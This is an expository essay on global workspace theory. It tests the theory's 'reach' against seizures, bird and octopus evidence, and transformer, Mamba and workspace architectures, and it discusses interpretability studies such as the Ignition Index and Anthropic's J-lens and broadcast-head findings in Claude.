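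Seizures are therefore a serious problem for the reach reading. Its defender could reply that reach gives a brain only the capacity for a workspace and that a seizure prevents the brain from using it, but then something besides reach determines whether the workspace operates. The role reading can explain the loss of awareness, but only if broadcast is defined as carrying a particular content. Otherwise a seizure would closely resemble ignition, since it too can be sudden, self-sustaining and dominant over other activity. The anatomical reading avoids this problem because it requires broadcast as well as long axons.

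This evidence isn't decisive. Even generalised seizures affect some regions more than others, and some people can continue a simple task during a mild one. A defender of the reach reading could argue that the seizure has disabled a few essential processors.

### Crows, fish and octopuses

In 2020 Andreas Nieder, Lysann Wagener and Paul Rinnert reported an experiment in which two crows had to indicate whether they had seen a faint visual stimulus. The crows couldn't prepare their response because the cue showing them how to respond came only after a delay. The researchers recorded single neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, the largest hub in Shanahan and colleagues' map. At first the activity mainly reflected the strength of the stimulus, but later it predicted whether the crow would report seeing something.

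This resembles the two waves of activity in the 2005 GNW model but happens in a brain without a six-layered cortex, so it is evidence against any version of the anatomical reading that requires pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3. A version that requires only long axons remains possible, because birds also have neurons that link distant parts of the forebrain. The contrast with mammals may also be less sharp than it once seemed, since Martin Stacho, Onur Güntürkün and colleagues reported in 2020 that fibres in sensory regions of the bird forebrain form arrangements that resemble columns and layers.

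The crow experiment only partly supports the role reading. It shows that activity in one hub predicts a report, but not that the same content reached memory, evaluation and the control of movement. Someone who thinks the theory requires cortical layers could also argue that the crows' reports were trained responses without awareness. That is possible, but without a reason other than the missing layers, they would be assuming their conclusion.

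Zacks and Jablonka describe a way to look for consciousness without first choosing a type of neuron. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka had proposed that an open-ended kind of learning indicates minimal consciousness. An animal with this ability can tell apart new patterns with many features and connect a signal to a delayed outcome. It can also change the value it gives to what it has learned, and build new associations on old ones. On their account, all vertebrates have minimal consciousness, and so do some arthropods and the group of molluscs that includes octopuses.

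An octopus is a harder case for the anatomical reading than a crow, because its brain evolved separately from those of vertebrates and has nothing that corresponds to a cortex. But learning tests don't show whether an octopus has a workspace, since separate circuits might produce each ability without any broadcast. To find out, researchers would have to identify a content in its brain, alter it, and see whether several abilities changed together.

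## What dense attention reaches and what it does not broadcast

Nobody can yet run such an experiment on an octopus, but researchers with access to a language model's weights can record and change every number in it. Nearly all language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer has no axons, but its attention mechanism can bring information to each position in a text directly from every earlier one. If reach alone were enough for a global workspace, a transformer might seem to have one even before training.

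### How a transformer works

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a position, where the model represents it by a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, writes one layer's work as

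*x*i′ = *x*i + Attn(*x*)i + MLP(*x*i),

where *x*i is the vector at position *i* as it enters the layer, *x*i′ is the vector as it leaves, and *x* stands for the vectors at all positions. Attn is attention, which moves information between positions. MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time, in most models after attention has added its part. Because layers add to the stream, whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later one cancels it.

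After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and starts again.

Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work side by side, each with its own learned weights. From the vector at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors. The query represents what kind of information would be useful at that position, the key represents what the position has to offer, and the value is what a reader receives from it. To score position *j* as a source for position *i*, the head compares *i*'s query with *j*'s key:

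*s*ij = *q*i · *k*j / √*d*.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and *d* is the length of the query. The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix the values:

*a*ij = e^*s*ij / Σm e^*s*im

*o*i = Σj *a*ij*v*j

Both sums run over position *i* and all the positions before it.

Two positions can attend to the same values and receive different results. Suppose an attention head at position 3 gives positions 1, 2 and 3 scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Real values are vectors, but if they were the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, position 3 would receive about 14.2. Now suppose the same head at position 4 gives those three positions scores of 0, 1 and 2, and gives position 4 itself a score too low to matter.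 Position 4 would then receive about 25.8.

### How far attention reaches

In a text of 1,000 tokens, position 1 attends only to itself, position 2 attends to two positions, and position 1,000 attends to all 1,000. That makes 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 pairs for each head in each layer. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads would compute more than 512 million weights for this one text. Cortical wiring thins out with distance, but in dense attention, tokens from far back in the text are just as available as recent ones.

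All these links run from earlier positions to later ones, however. Leaving out the 1,000 cases in which a position reads itself, 499,500 of the 999,000 possible one-way links exist, a density of 0.5, which is lower than the macaque map's 0.66. Relays can't replace the missing backward links, because a chain of forward links never leads back. If positions are the processors, a transformer fails even the reach reading's test, which is that every processor can influence every other. It also lacks the loops that sustain ignition in the GNW's simulations. A defender of the reach reading could relax the test to require only that every earlier position can influence the latest one, which dense attention guarantees.

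Depth adds a further restriction, because a result that first appears in layer 20 can influence only the layers above it, at the same position or later ones. For a lower layer to use the result, the model has to output a token and read it back in. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, whereas the vector behind it has thousands of entries. This narrow route is more like a workspace than attention is, because it carries one selected item that every later position can read. But the model has to output that item, whereas a person can be conscious of something without saying it.

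A link may also have almost no effect. A position whose score is 10 below the highest gets about 0.00005 times the highest weight. Attention weights never quite reach zero, so a map of the links is always complete and therefore shows little about which contents make a difference.

### Private reading and public broadcast

A small language model built for testing workspace theory makes the contrast with broadcast exact. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, describe a model whose modules can communicate only through a workspace. In each round, every module writes a packet of information, and the workspace sends out the mixture

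*b* = Σe π*e* *p*e,

where *p*e is the packet from module *e* and π*e* is its weight. The weights come from the same exponential formula that attention uses. But attention's weights, *a*ij, have a subscript for the reader, *i*, and the workspace's weights have none. The model sets them once, and every module receives the same *b*. If the worked example followed this rule with the first set of scores, positions 3 and 4 would both receive 14.2.

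A workspace connects different processors, whereas attention connects copies of one processor working on different tokens, because each transformer layer applies the same weights at every position.

The attention formula does not limit how much is available at once. A head keeps a key and a value for every position, so the amount available grows with the text. Sources do compete for weight at each reading position, because the weights there add up to 1 and more for one source means less for the rest. But this competition is separate for each reading position, so different positions can give the most weight to different sources. In the attentional blink, by contrast, one item keeps another from becoming available to the whole system.

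Still, the formula allows broadcast. If, at every later position, a head gave 90% of its weight to position 12, the content of position 12 would reach all of them. A model might learn to do this in training when the same information is useful at many positions. The design doesn't require it, so one has to look inside a trained model to find out whether it happens.

### The residual stream as a shared channel

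A better case for a workspace in transformers treats the attention heads and MLPs as the processors. Each has its own weights, and training can give them different functions. They all write to the residual stream, and later ones can read what earlier ones wrote. Content that layer 5 adds at one position is therefore available at that position to many different processors, namely every head and MLP from layer 6 upwards.

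*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (Tait, Rode and Bensemann, 2026) treats the residual stream as the candidate workspace and rates four families of models, GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, on six markers. Without tools or added memory, all four got the same ratings. Evidence was partial for global availability, for having several independent producers and consumers, and for selection, and weak for limited capacity. The other two markers were absent: contents that persist under controlled updating, and goals that shape what enters the workspace and which action follows.

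These ratings are based on public information about the architecture, and the authors had low confidence in all the partial ones. Such an assessment can show that nobody built a limited store into the model, but not that training produced none, since a trained model might confine its most widely used contents to a small part of the stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports recent evidence of such a bottleneck, and Dehaene and Naccache accept that training can create a workspace in an architecture that starts without one.

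Some models have mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token's vector to a few specialised subnetworks, called experts, and leaves the others idle. Tait and colleagues note that the router selects which computation to run, not a content for general use as a workspace does. This is close to the opposite of broadcast, because if a layer has 256 experts and the router picks eight, the other 248 never receive the vector.

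The ratings also depend on what counts as part of the system. When Tait and colleagues included the tools and memory around GPT, the ratings for persistence and goals rose from absent to partial. The conversation history and the results of earlier tool calls stay available outside the network, and the surrounding program runs the tools the model selects.

### Adding a bottleneck

Designers can also add the limited store that attention lacks, as Goyal and colleagues did with shared memory slots in their 2021 design. The Perceiver, which DeepMind introduced the same year, uses attention to bring information from a large input into a small set of internal vectors, which then exchange information among themselves. A 224-by-224-pixel image has 50,176 positions, so attention between all of them would involve about 2.5 billion pairs. Attention from 512 internal vectors to the same image involves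 about 26 million.

A 2023 report led by Patrick Butlin and Robert Long listed indicators of consciousness drawn from several theories and applied them to existing systems. According to The Decoder's *Researchers identify potential indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, the report found that GPT-3 lacked most features of a global workspace and that the Perceiver came closer but also fell short. One gap in the Perceiver's design is that its internal vectors read from the input but send nothing back to the parts that encode it, so it has a bottleneck but no broadcast to the processors that feed it.

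He and Wu showed that a model with a full workspace may not use it as workspace theory describes. Their model has 6.9 million parameters and answers questions about a small world of four people, four objects and four places. One module can read only who holds each object, another only where each person is, and two more have no memory. Answering "Where is the football?" therefore requires the first two modules to communicate. The first might send the holder's name, and the second would then look up that person's location in its own memory. Or the message might already contain the answer, so that the second module only passes it on. Workspace theory describes the first arrangement, but both give correct answers, and both fail if the channel is cut.

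To tell them apart, He and Wu moved a message from one run of the model to another. In the receiving run, Jeff had the football and was in the room, while Bill was in the hospital. In the supplying run, Bill had the football and was in the kitchen. The receiving module would output "room" if it did not use the new message, and "kitchen" if it passed on a finished answer. It could output "hospital" only by combining the message with its own memory.

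Their four main models answered 98% of such questions correctly, and switching off the workspace lowered their accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points. After the swap, the models gave the combined answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it. The message worked by changing what the receiving module looked up. When He and Wu kept the new message but restored the module's original memory queries, the models returned to the original answer in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

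Other models with a workspace behaved differently. One, in which a single module could read all the records, hardly used its broadcast. Of two models that differed only in their training data, one combined the message with its own memory and the other just passed on an answer. So building a broadcast channel does not guarantee the exchange that the theory describes. The same test worked on one part of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary transformer, which suggests that it could be used to study models designed without a workspace in mind.

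Broadcast can also happen outside the network. *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs* (Shang, 2026) proposes a system in which several copies of a language model have different roles. In each cycle, one copy suggests some thoughts, another scores each from −5 to +5, and a third picks a winner. The program then adds that thought to every copy's input. Attention still operates inside each copy, but selection and broadcast happen in the text they share. Tait and colleagues gave mostly strong ratings to five earlier systems of this type, including Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's. They caution that the designers had set out to match the theory, so the ratings don't show that language models tend towards a workspace on their own.

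### Giving up direct reach

Other designs instead reduce what each position can read, because dense attention takes a lot of computation on long texts. Doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the number of pairs of positions.

With windowed attention, each position attends only to the most recent positions. A window of 4,096 tokens cuts the pairs in a 100,000-token text from about 5 billion to about 400 million per head and layer. Each layer can pass content forward by another window, so a stack of 32 layers could in principle carry it 32 × 4,096, or about 131,000 tokens. But content from 100,000 tokens back would need at least 25 steps, and the positions in between would have to copy it forward before the later position had formed its query. With dense attention, the later position can attend directly to a detail even if nothing marked it as important at the time.

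In sparse attention, each position attends to a limited number of earlier positions, say 2,048, selected from the whole text. The capacity limit applies separately to each position, so two positions may attend to entirely different sets. Hybrid models mix layer types and might use dense attention in every fourth layer and a less compute-intensive method in the others, which leaves a direct route between distant positions at only some depths.

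State-space models such as Mamba dispense with attention altogether. Each layer keeps a state, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates with every token:

*h*t = *A*t*h*t−1 + *B*t*x*t

*y*t = *C*t*h*t

Here *x*t is the new input, *h*t is the updated state and *y*t is the output. *A*t controls how much of the old state is kept, *B*t controls what enters the state, and *C*t controls what the layer reads out. In Mamba, all three depend on the current token. The first token can affect the thousandth only through 999 updates. If each update kept 99% of a content, about 0.004% would remain at the end. But a trained model can keep selected contents for much longer by holding the relevant part of *A*t close to 1.

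| Design | Direct reading of any earlier position | Same content for every reader | Limit on what is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | Yes | No | Length of the text |
| Windowed attention | Only inside the window | No | Size of the window |
| Sparse attention | Only the positions a reader picks | No | A fixed number for each reader |
| State-space model | No | Shared state, but each position reads it differently | Size of the state |
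| He and Wu's workspace | No, modules read the broadcast | Yes | One mixed message per round |

Mamba has less direct reach than a transformer, but it is more like a workspace in one respect. New content competes with old for room in a store of fixed size, and everything later depends on what that store retains. Someone who thinks a limited store is essential to a workspace might expect Mamba to be a better candidate for one than a transformer.

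### The Ignition Index

Rahbar predicted that transformers would have the better claim, reasoning that workspace theory treats "content-dependent all-to-all routing" as the critical feature. This is a doubtful reading, because the theory requires that one content be selected for the whole system. But the prediction is specific enough to test. If attention acts as broadcast, information should become readable abruptly inside a transformer, as in ignition, and more gradually in Mamba.

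The study covered 12 models: nine ordinary transformers, two versions of Mamba, and Huginn, a transformer that runs the same block of layers repeatedly. At every layer, Rahbar trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read one property from the residual stream. The seven tasks included judging whether a sentence was grammatical and identifying the type of name it contained. Rahbar also weakened the input by blanking out tokens, in six steps from none of them to all of them. For each model, task and step, he fitted an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy:

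accuracy(ℓ) = *y*min + (*y*max − *y*min) / (1 + e^−β(ℓ − ℓ0)),

where ℓ is the layer, ℓ0 is the layer at which accuracy is halfway up, and *y*min and *y*max are its lowest and highest levels. The steepness, β, is the Ignition Index.

The average index was 130.0 for the nine transformers and 68.7 for Mamba. When Rahbar shuffled the labels so that there was nothing real to learn, the average across 11 models fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index reflects something about language. He concludes that attention is the mechanism behind the abrupt transitions.

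The individual results support this much less well than the averages do. Pythia 70M, a small transformer with dense attention, scored 60.5, below both versions of Mamba. GPT-2 Small scored 104.7, also below the smaller Mamba's 111.5. Dense attention evidently doesn't guarantee a high score. Something is also wrong with Mamba's reported average, which is lower than both versions' scores (111.5 and 78.9). Rahbar explains that each model type's average pools all the separate fits, but pooling the same fits would still give a figure between the two scores. A plain average of the models' scores gives 149 for the transformers and 95 for Mamba, a gap of 57% rather than the 89% the paper reports.

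The fairest comparison is between Pythia 1.4B and Mamba 1.4B, which are the same size and were trained on the same text. Pythia scored 175.7 (95% confidence interval 76 to 254) and Mamba scored 111.5 (29 to 204). The difference is in the direction Rahbar predicted, but the confidence intervals mostly overlap. Mamba also has twice as many layers, which could by itself spread out a transition.

The index may also be unable to measure differences of this size. By the paper's formula, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% of its range over 4.39/β layers, so an index of 130 means a climb over about 0.03 of a layer and an index of 68.7 means about 0.06. The probes measure accuracy only once per layer, so they can't show which of these climbs is steeper. Nearly a quarter of the fits hit Rahbar's maximum of 300. Most of these came from inputs with at least 80% of the tokens blanked out, where the probes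 had little to detect. The gap between the two types of model remained when he removed these fits, with averages of 77.2 and 36.4, so the maximum alone doesn't explain it.

In people, ignition is an abrupt response to a gradually strengthened stimulus, whereas the index measures how abruptly a property becomes readable from one layer to the next. Rahbar did vary the strength of the input and expected stronger inputs to give steeper curves, but this didn't happen consistently, and several models had their steepest curves when much of the input was missing. A probe also shows that information is present in the stream but not, as Rahbar acknowledges, that later layers use it, which broadcast requires.

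The study therefore finds a difference between these transformers and two versions of Mamba but doesn't show that all-to-all reading causes it. It also couldn't have detected an effect of reach. Gemma 2, whose two versions had the highest scores by depth, uses a 4,096-token window in half its layers, but the test sentences were too short for the window to matter. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with different windows, give them texts longer than the shortest window, and alter a content to see which later computations change.

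### Current assessments

Finding out whether a language model has a workspace would only partly settle whether it is conscious, and assessments of that larger question vary enormously. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) combined indicators from many theories in a statistical model. They sorted the theories by the level at which each places consciousness: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the living organism, or the organism in its environment. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they weighted the levels and interpreted the evidence. They stress that this range shows how sensitive the method is to its assumptions and isn't an estimate. A finding about workspaces would greatly change the result only for someone who already thinks consciousness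 depends on computation.

Butlin and colleagues now use four conditions for a workspace, adapted from the 2023 report. A transformer's design partly meets each one before any training.

| Condition | What it requires | What the transformer design provides |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | Specialised subsystems that work in parallel | Parallel heads, which specialise only through training |
| Bottleneck | A workspace of limited capacity and selective attention | Selective reading, but no limited store |
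| Global broadcast | Information in the workspace goes to all modules | A stream that only later layers can read |
| Selection | Current contents influence what enters next | Queries that depend on what is already in the stream |

Butlin and colleagues applied these conditions to evidence about the internal workings of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and separated three claims of increasing strength. They consider the evidence strong that some of Claude's internal representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that most are not. They see signs, but aren't convinced, that these representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters it and what effects it has. They leave open the strongest claim, that the stream is a workspace of the kind the theory describes, which connects specialised modules and sends the same information to each. They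 add that this picture may be idealised even for the human brain.

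## A broadcast structure that training produced in a language model

The evidence that Butlin and colleagues assessed comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper published in July 2026. In it, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small set of internal directions whose content many parts of the network use. Nobody designed this structure. The base model already had it before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so learning to predict text seems to be enough to produce it.

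In experiments on people, the usual sign that someone is conscious of something is that they can report it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore began by looking for directions in the residual stream that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. They then tested whether the same directions also serve the other functions of a workspace.

### The Jacobian lens

A vector in the middle of the model affects the output through every layer above it, and the effect depends on the rest of the text. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces all those layers with a single matrix that captures the average effect:

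1. Choose a layer ℓ and a position *t*, and imagine a tiny change to the vector *h* there.
2. Calculate how far this would shift the final-layer vectors at position *t* and at every later position. The table of these effects, with one entry for each pair of input and output numbers, is called a Jacobian.
3. Average the Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 varied prompts. The result is one matrix per layer, *J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*final,t′ / ∂*h*ℓ,t, where *t*′ is *t* or any later position.
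4. Multiply a vector from layer ℓ by this matrix and convert the result into word scores in the same way as the model does at its last layer: lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*U norm(*J*ℓ*h*)).

Here *W*U is the model's own matrix that turns a final vector into a score for each token, norm rescales the vector, and softmax is the exponential formula that attention also uses. The output is a ranked list of the words the vector tends to make the model say.

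Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. Suppose adding a small amount of one direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one prompt and by 1 in another. A second direction raises it by 4 in the first prompt and lowers it by 4 in the second. Both directions can affect whether the model outputs "spider", but their average effects are 2 and 0, so the lens links only the first to the word.

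Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost anything in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of vectors that one can build from only a few of them:

*h* = Σ *a*w*v*w, with every *a*w ≥ 0 and at most *k* of them above zero.

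Here *v*w is the J-lens vector for token *w*, *a*w is its strength, and *k* is usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an actual vector is the mixture of this kind closest to it. This part accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the stream, so most of what the model represents lies outside J-space.

J-space has meaningful content only in the middle of the model. In roughly the first third of the layers the lens gives noise, and in the last few it gives the next word. The researchers use the term "workspace layers" for those between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

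### One content, several uses

Claude completes the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

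Broadcast requires content to be available for more than one purpose. To test this, the researchers took unfinished sentences about France's capital, language and continent, and made the same swap in each, replacing "France" with "China". The model then completed each sentence correctly for China. Across 16 kinds of sentence, including some about months, animals or numbers, the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 swaps, and in 101 when the swaps were made at double strength.

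Even the higher figure is only 53%. Most failures occurred when the original concept was weak in J-space. Countries were the strongest and swapped most reliably, while number words were the weakest. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or its working representation of a number may not align with the vector for the number's name.

The researchers also split each concept's representation into a part inside J-space and a part outside it. In 90 two-step questions, swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest, which was much larger, did so in 28%. That figure fell to 6% when they also held the J-space part fixed, which kept the swap from changing it indirectly. Information can therefore be in the residual stream, where every later layer could read it, and still have little effect on the model's reasoning.

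Some tasks don't use J-space content even when it is relevant. While Claude was processing a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in J-space whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the language Claude named, and changed its example of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a guide to the method, describes these as two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for report and flexible reasoning. Similarly, the processors in the 1998 Stroop model could do familiar tasks without the workspace.

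Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position confirmed the division on a larger scale. At the heaviest level of removal, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on mathematics fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

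### Which weights carry J-space content

Gurnee and colleagues found that the trained weights favour J-space on both routes that information takes through a transformer, up through the layers and across positions through attention.

For the first route, they fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and measured the size of its output relative to its typical output for random directions. J-lens vectors scored about 1 before the workspace layers, rose to about 10 within them, and fell again near the end. The directions that individual neurons write to stayed near 1 throughout. This test is only a rough guide to normal operation, because an MLP normally receives many contents at once and its response to each may depend on the others.

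For the second route, they looked for attention heads that specialise in relaying J-space content. One part of a head's weights, *W*OV, determines what it passes on. The researchers scored this part in two ways:

- Gain is the average size of *W*OV*v* when *v* is a J-lens vector, compared with random directions.
- Label preservation is whether the content comes out recognisable. If the head receives "spider" and its output is closer to "spider" than to any other J-lens vector, it scores 1. If "spider" is only the third closest, it scores ⅓. The researchers then compared the average with the head's score on random directions, so that a head that copies everything gets no credit.

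The researchers ranked the heads in the workspace layers on each measure, took each head's worse rank, and called the top 1% broadcast heads. Some heads will always make up the top 1%, so for comparison they also chose the best heads for several other sets of directions, including the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which keeps all the angles between them. The heads chosen for the real J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those chosen for any comparison set.

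The researchers then disabled the broadcast heads and compared the effect with disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers.

| Measure | Nothing disabled | Random heads | Broadcast heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-space words retained, at the most affected layers | 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept | 0.54 | Slightly higher | 0.09 |
| Positions where the top next-token prediction changed | 0% | 2% | 5% |

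For the second measure, they added a concept's J-lens vector to the user's message, told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and asked what it noticed. To answer, the model has to carry the concept from the message to its reply, which the broadcast heads seem to do. Most next-token predictions don't depend on earlier content in this way, so those predictions changed little.

Butlin and colleagues find the evidence about these heads inconclusive because the scores are averages. A head with a good score could be relaying only one region of J-space, such as place names, or relaying all of it inaccurately. They would be more convinced by heads that relay most of J-space accurately. The disabling experiment shows that the heads matter as a group, but not how much of J-space each one relays.

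### Equal reach, unequal broadcast

The architecture lets every head in a layer read from the same earlier positions in the residual stream and write its results back for every later layer to use. Only a few heads became broadcasters, and these were concentrated in the first half of the workspace layers. A head there has more layers above it to influence, so depth may have played some part. But depth can't explain the differences between heads in the same layer, which come from the weights they learned in training.

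The same applies to the contents. Every later layer can read every direction in the residual stream, but the MLPs amplify some directions about ten times as much as others. This access made broadcast possible but did not by itself determine which contents the model would broadcast or which heads would relay them. Similarly, in Castro and colleagues' simulations of the human cortex, networks with identical links behaved differently when the strengths of those links changed.

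*Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap between possible and effective connections by treating attention heads as brain regions. It measured the link from one head to a later one by how strongly the first writes into directions that the second reads. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 12 heads, so each has 9,504 possible links between heads in different layers (66 pairs of layers × 144 pairs of heads).

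The two models used these links differently. Li and colleagues ran both on the same text and compared the strength of each link with how closely the activity of the two heads rose and fell together. In Pythia, the correlation was 0.40 in the first third of the layers and −0.07 in the last. In GPT-2 it was 0.20 in both the middle and last thirds. The models also encode word position differently, so training may not account for the whole difference.

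Li and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing GPT-2 Small with a copy given random weights, which has exactly the same architecture and so the same possible links between heads. They grouped heads by their activity and checked the groups against a known circuit of 26 heads, in seven roles, that picks out the indirect object of a sentence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the trained model's groups scored about 0.4 and the random model's scored 0.05, so the organisation came from training. The study did not look for a workspace, and its map leaves out the MLPs, but the same method could show whether Claude's broadcast heads form a rich club.

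Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, suggests that training produces a shared format because it solves a coordination problem. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts at the word "Jordan", before it is clear which of them will be needed. Many later circuits might need "basketball", and many other names might lead to it. If they all use one direction for it, no pair of circuits needs its own code. Two circuits that communicate only with each other gain nothing from this and may use a private direction. Goyal and colleagues had given a similar reason for building a shared store into a network. Claude seems to have developed something comparable during training because it was useful.

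### How much fits, and how it gets in

About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a position, but this overstates the number of separate ideas. After the model read only the word "shark", J-space also contained "whale", "fish" and "ocean". To count ideas, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them were in J-space. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were in J-space at any time, and only one or two at any single layer. The total of about six did not grow as the list went on.

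When all 80 words belonged to one category, nearly all of them appeared by the time the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. The model was evidently representing the category rather than storing the list. When the category changed, say from animals to colours, most of the old words disappeared after a single new one.

This looks like a limited workspace where new content displaces old, but the limit applies separately at each position in the text. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 of these small stores, and later positions can read any earlier one through attention. A person who misses the second item in an attentional blink experiment has no such record to go back to.

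Competition for J-space's limited capacity was also mild. Claude could hold two concepts there at once, although it had trouble solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while keeping another concept in mind.

Dehaene and Naccache wanted to know whether content enters J-space abruptly, as ignition would require. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by blending two countries into one ambiguous input:

input = (1 − α) × country B + α × country A.

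They did this for 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences each, increasing α from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the model's representation shifted smoothly from B to A as α increased. From about the start of the workspace layers, it stayed close to B and then switched sharply to A.

Unlike Rahbar's index, this test measures the response to a gradual change in the input. But a country entered J-space even when the blend was most ambiguous, so the test shows an abrupt switch between two contents but does not show an abrupt threshold for entering J-space. The stream as a whole also switched sharply, though the switch developed somewhat sooner in J-space.

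### Directions instead of dedicated cells

J-space has no units of its own, as Dehaene and Naccache note, so its contents share ordinary units with everything else the model represents. They can share units because a space with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, where identical directions overlap by 1. If 25 other contents are active at equal strength, their combined overlap with a given content is about √25 × 0.016 = 0.08, which causes little interference. With 4,096 active, the total would be about 1, as strong as the content itself. J-lens vectors aren't random, since those for related words resemble one another, but the arithmetic shows that a shared code works only if few contents are active at once. Limited capacity could therefore come partly from the code, even without dedicated cells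 or a narrow channel.

Dehaene and Naccache propose looking for the same kind of code in recordings from large populations of prefrontal neurons. If the code is there, the brain's workspace is more like J-space than like the 1998 proposal. If it isn't, Claude's workspace works differently from the brain's.

They also suggested giving Claude a version of a test used on people and animals. In trace conditioning, a signal ends a second or two before the event it predicts. Learning the connection seems to require awareness when there is such a gap, but not when the signal and event overlap. The researchers used word sequences in which the first word determined the last, such as "violin" always leading to "river", with a varying number of other words between them. In preliminary results, disabling J-space impaired the model's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.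 In the brain, the workspace is supposed to bridge such gaps by keeping information active. Claude can instead read the first word again through attention, so J-space may be needed to retrieve or use that word rather than to keep it active.

### Whether the lens finds what it selects for

Butlin and colleagues object that the J-lens selects directions that strongly affect the model's output, so it isn't surprising that these directions also have strong effects inside the model. Those effects might come from many separate mechanisms, some useful for arithmetic, say, and others for creative writing. In that case Claude would have a set of privileged representations but no unified stream, let alone a workspace.

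This is a strong objection to the amplification result. A direction that affects the output can do so only through later layers, so one would expect the next layer to respond to it more than to a random direction. Comparing J-lens vectors with rotated versions doesn't answer the objection, because the rotated vectors no longer have the influence on the output that the lens selected for. A better comparison would use directions outside J-space that affect the output just as much.

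The swap experiments are harder to explain by influence alone. Influence could explain why replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers, but not why the same replacement produced the right capital in one sentence and the right continent in another. Different circuits must have processed the new content as "China". But some kinds of content may work differently, since the results for number words were poor.

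J-space may also only approximate the model's true workspace. Butlin and colleagues suggest that this workspace could be made of concepts, which the lens can detect only through single tokens. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may each have a token but express the same concept, while "sheepdog" may have no token. Counting active J-lens vectors could therefore miss some of the workspace's contents, which makes six a doubtful estimate of its capacity. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens is incomplete and note that a list of active words doesn't show how the model combines them.

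The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects the comparison with a workspace. He considers J-space trivial and unfalsifiable as a theory of consciousness, according to the newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*. He argues that the researchers "drop most requirements for a 'global workspace'" and keep those that come naturally with the ability to report something. He also objects that an older tool, the logit lens, finds much of the same structure. It applies the model's output matrix directly to the middle layers, as if they used the same coordinates as the last layer.

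Hoel is right that the comparison leaves out much of the theory. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they found no clearly separate modules and no loops that send content back to its source. But their experiments could have failed to support the comparison. The direction that makes the model say "Spanish" might not have also determined which author it names, and disabling the broadcast heads might have had no more effect than disabling random ones. The logit lens objection concerns how much credit the new tool deserves. If two different tools find the same structure, that is a reason to think the structure is real.

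Nanda reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company. He is convinced that language models keep intermediate results in a "cognitive space" that many circuits can use, and that the J-lens gives an approximate view of it. He is less sure about structural details such as the layer boundaries, the capacity and the broadcast measurements, some of which may have other explanations or not hold in other models.

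Anthropic found that in Claude, swapping an intermediate concept such as "spider" took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model works out the animal first. In some of the Qwen prompts Nanda looked at, the two swaps worked about equally well. He takes no firm position on whether the cognitive space is like a global workspace, and considers this the least interesting of the paper's claims.

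### Finding processors to broadcast to

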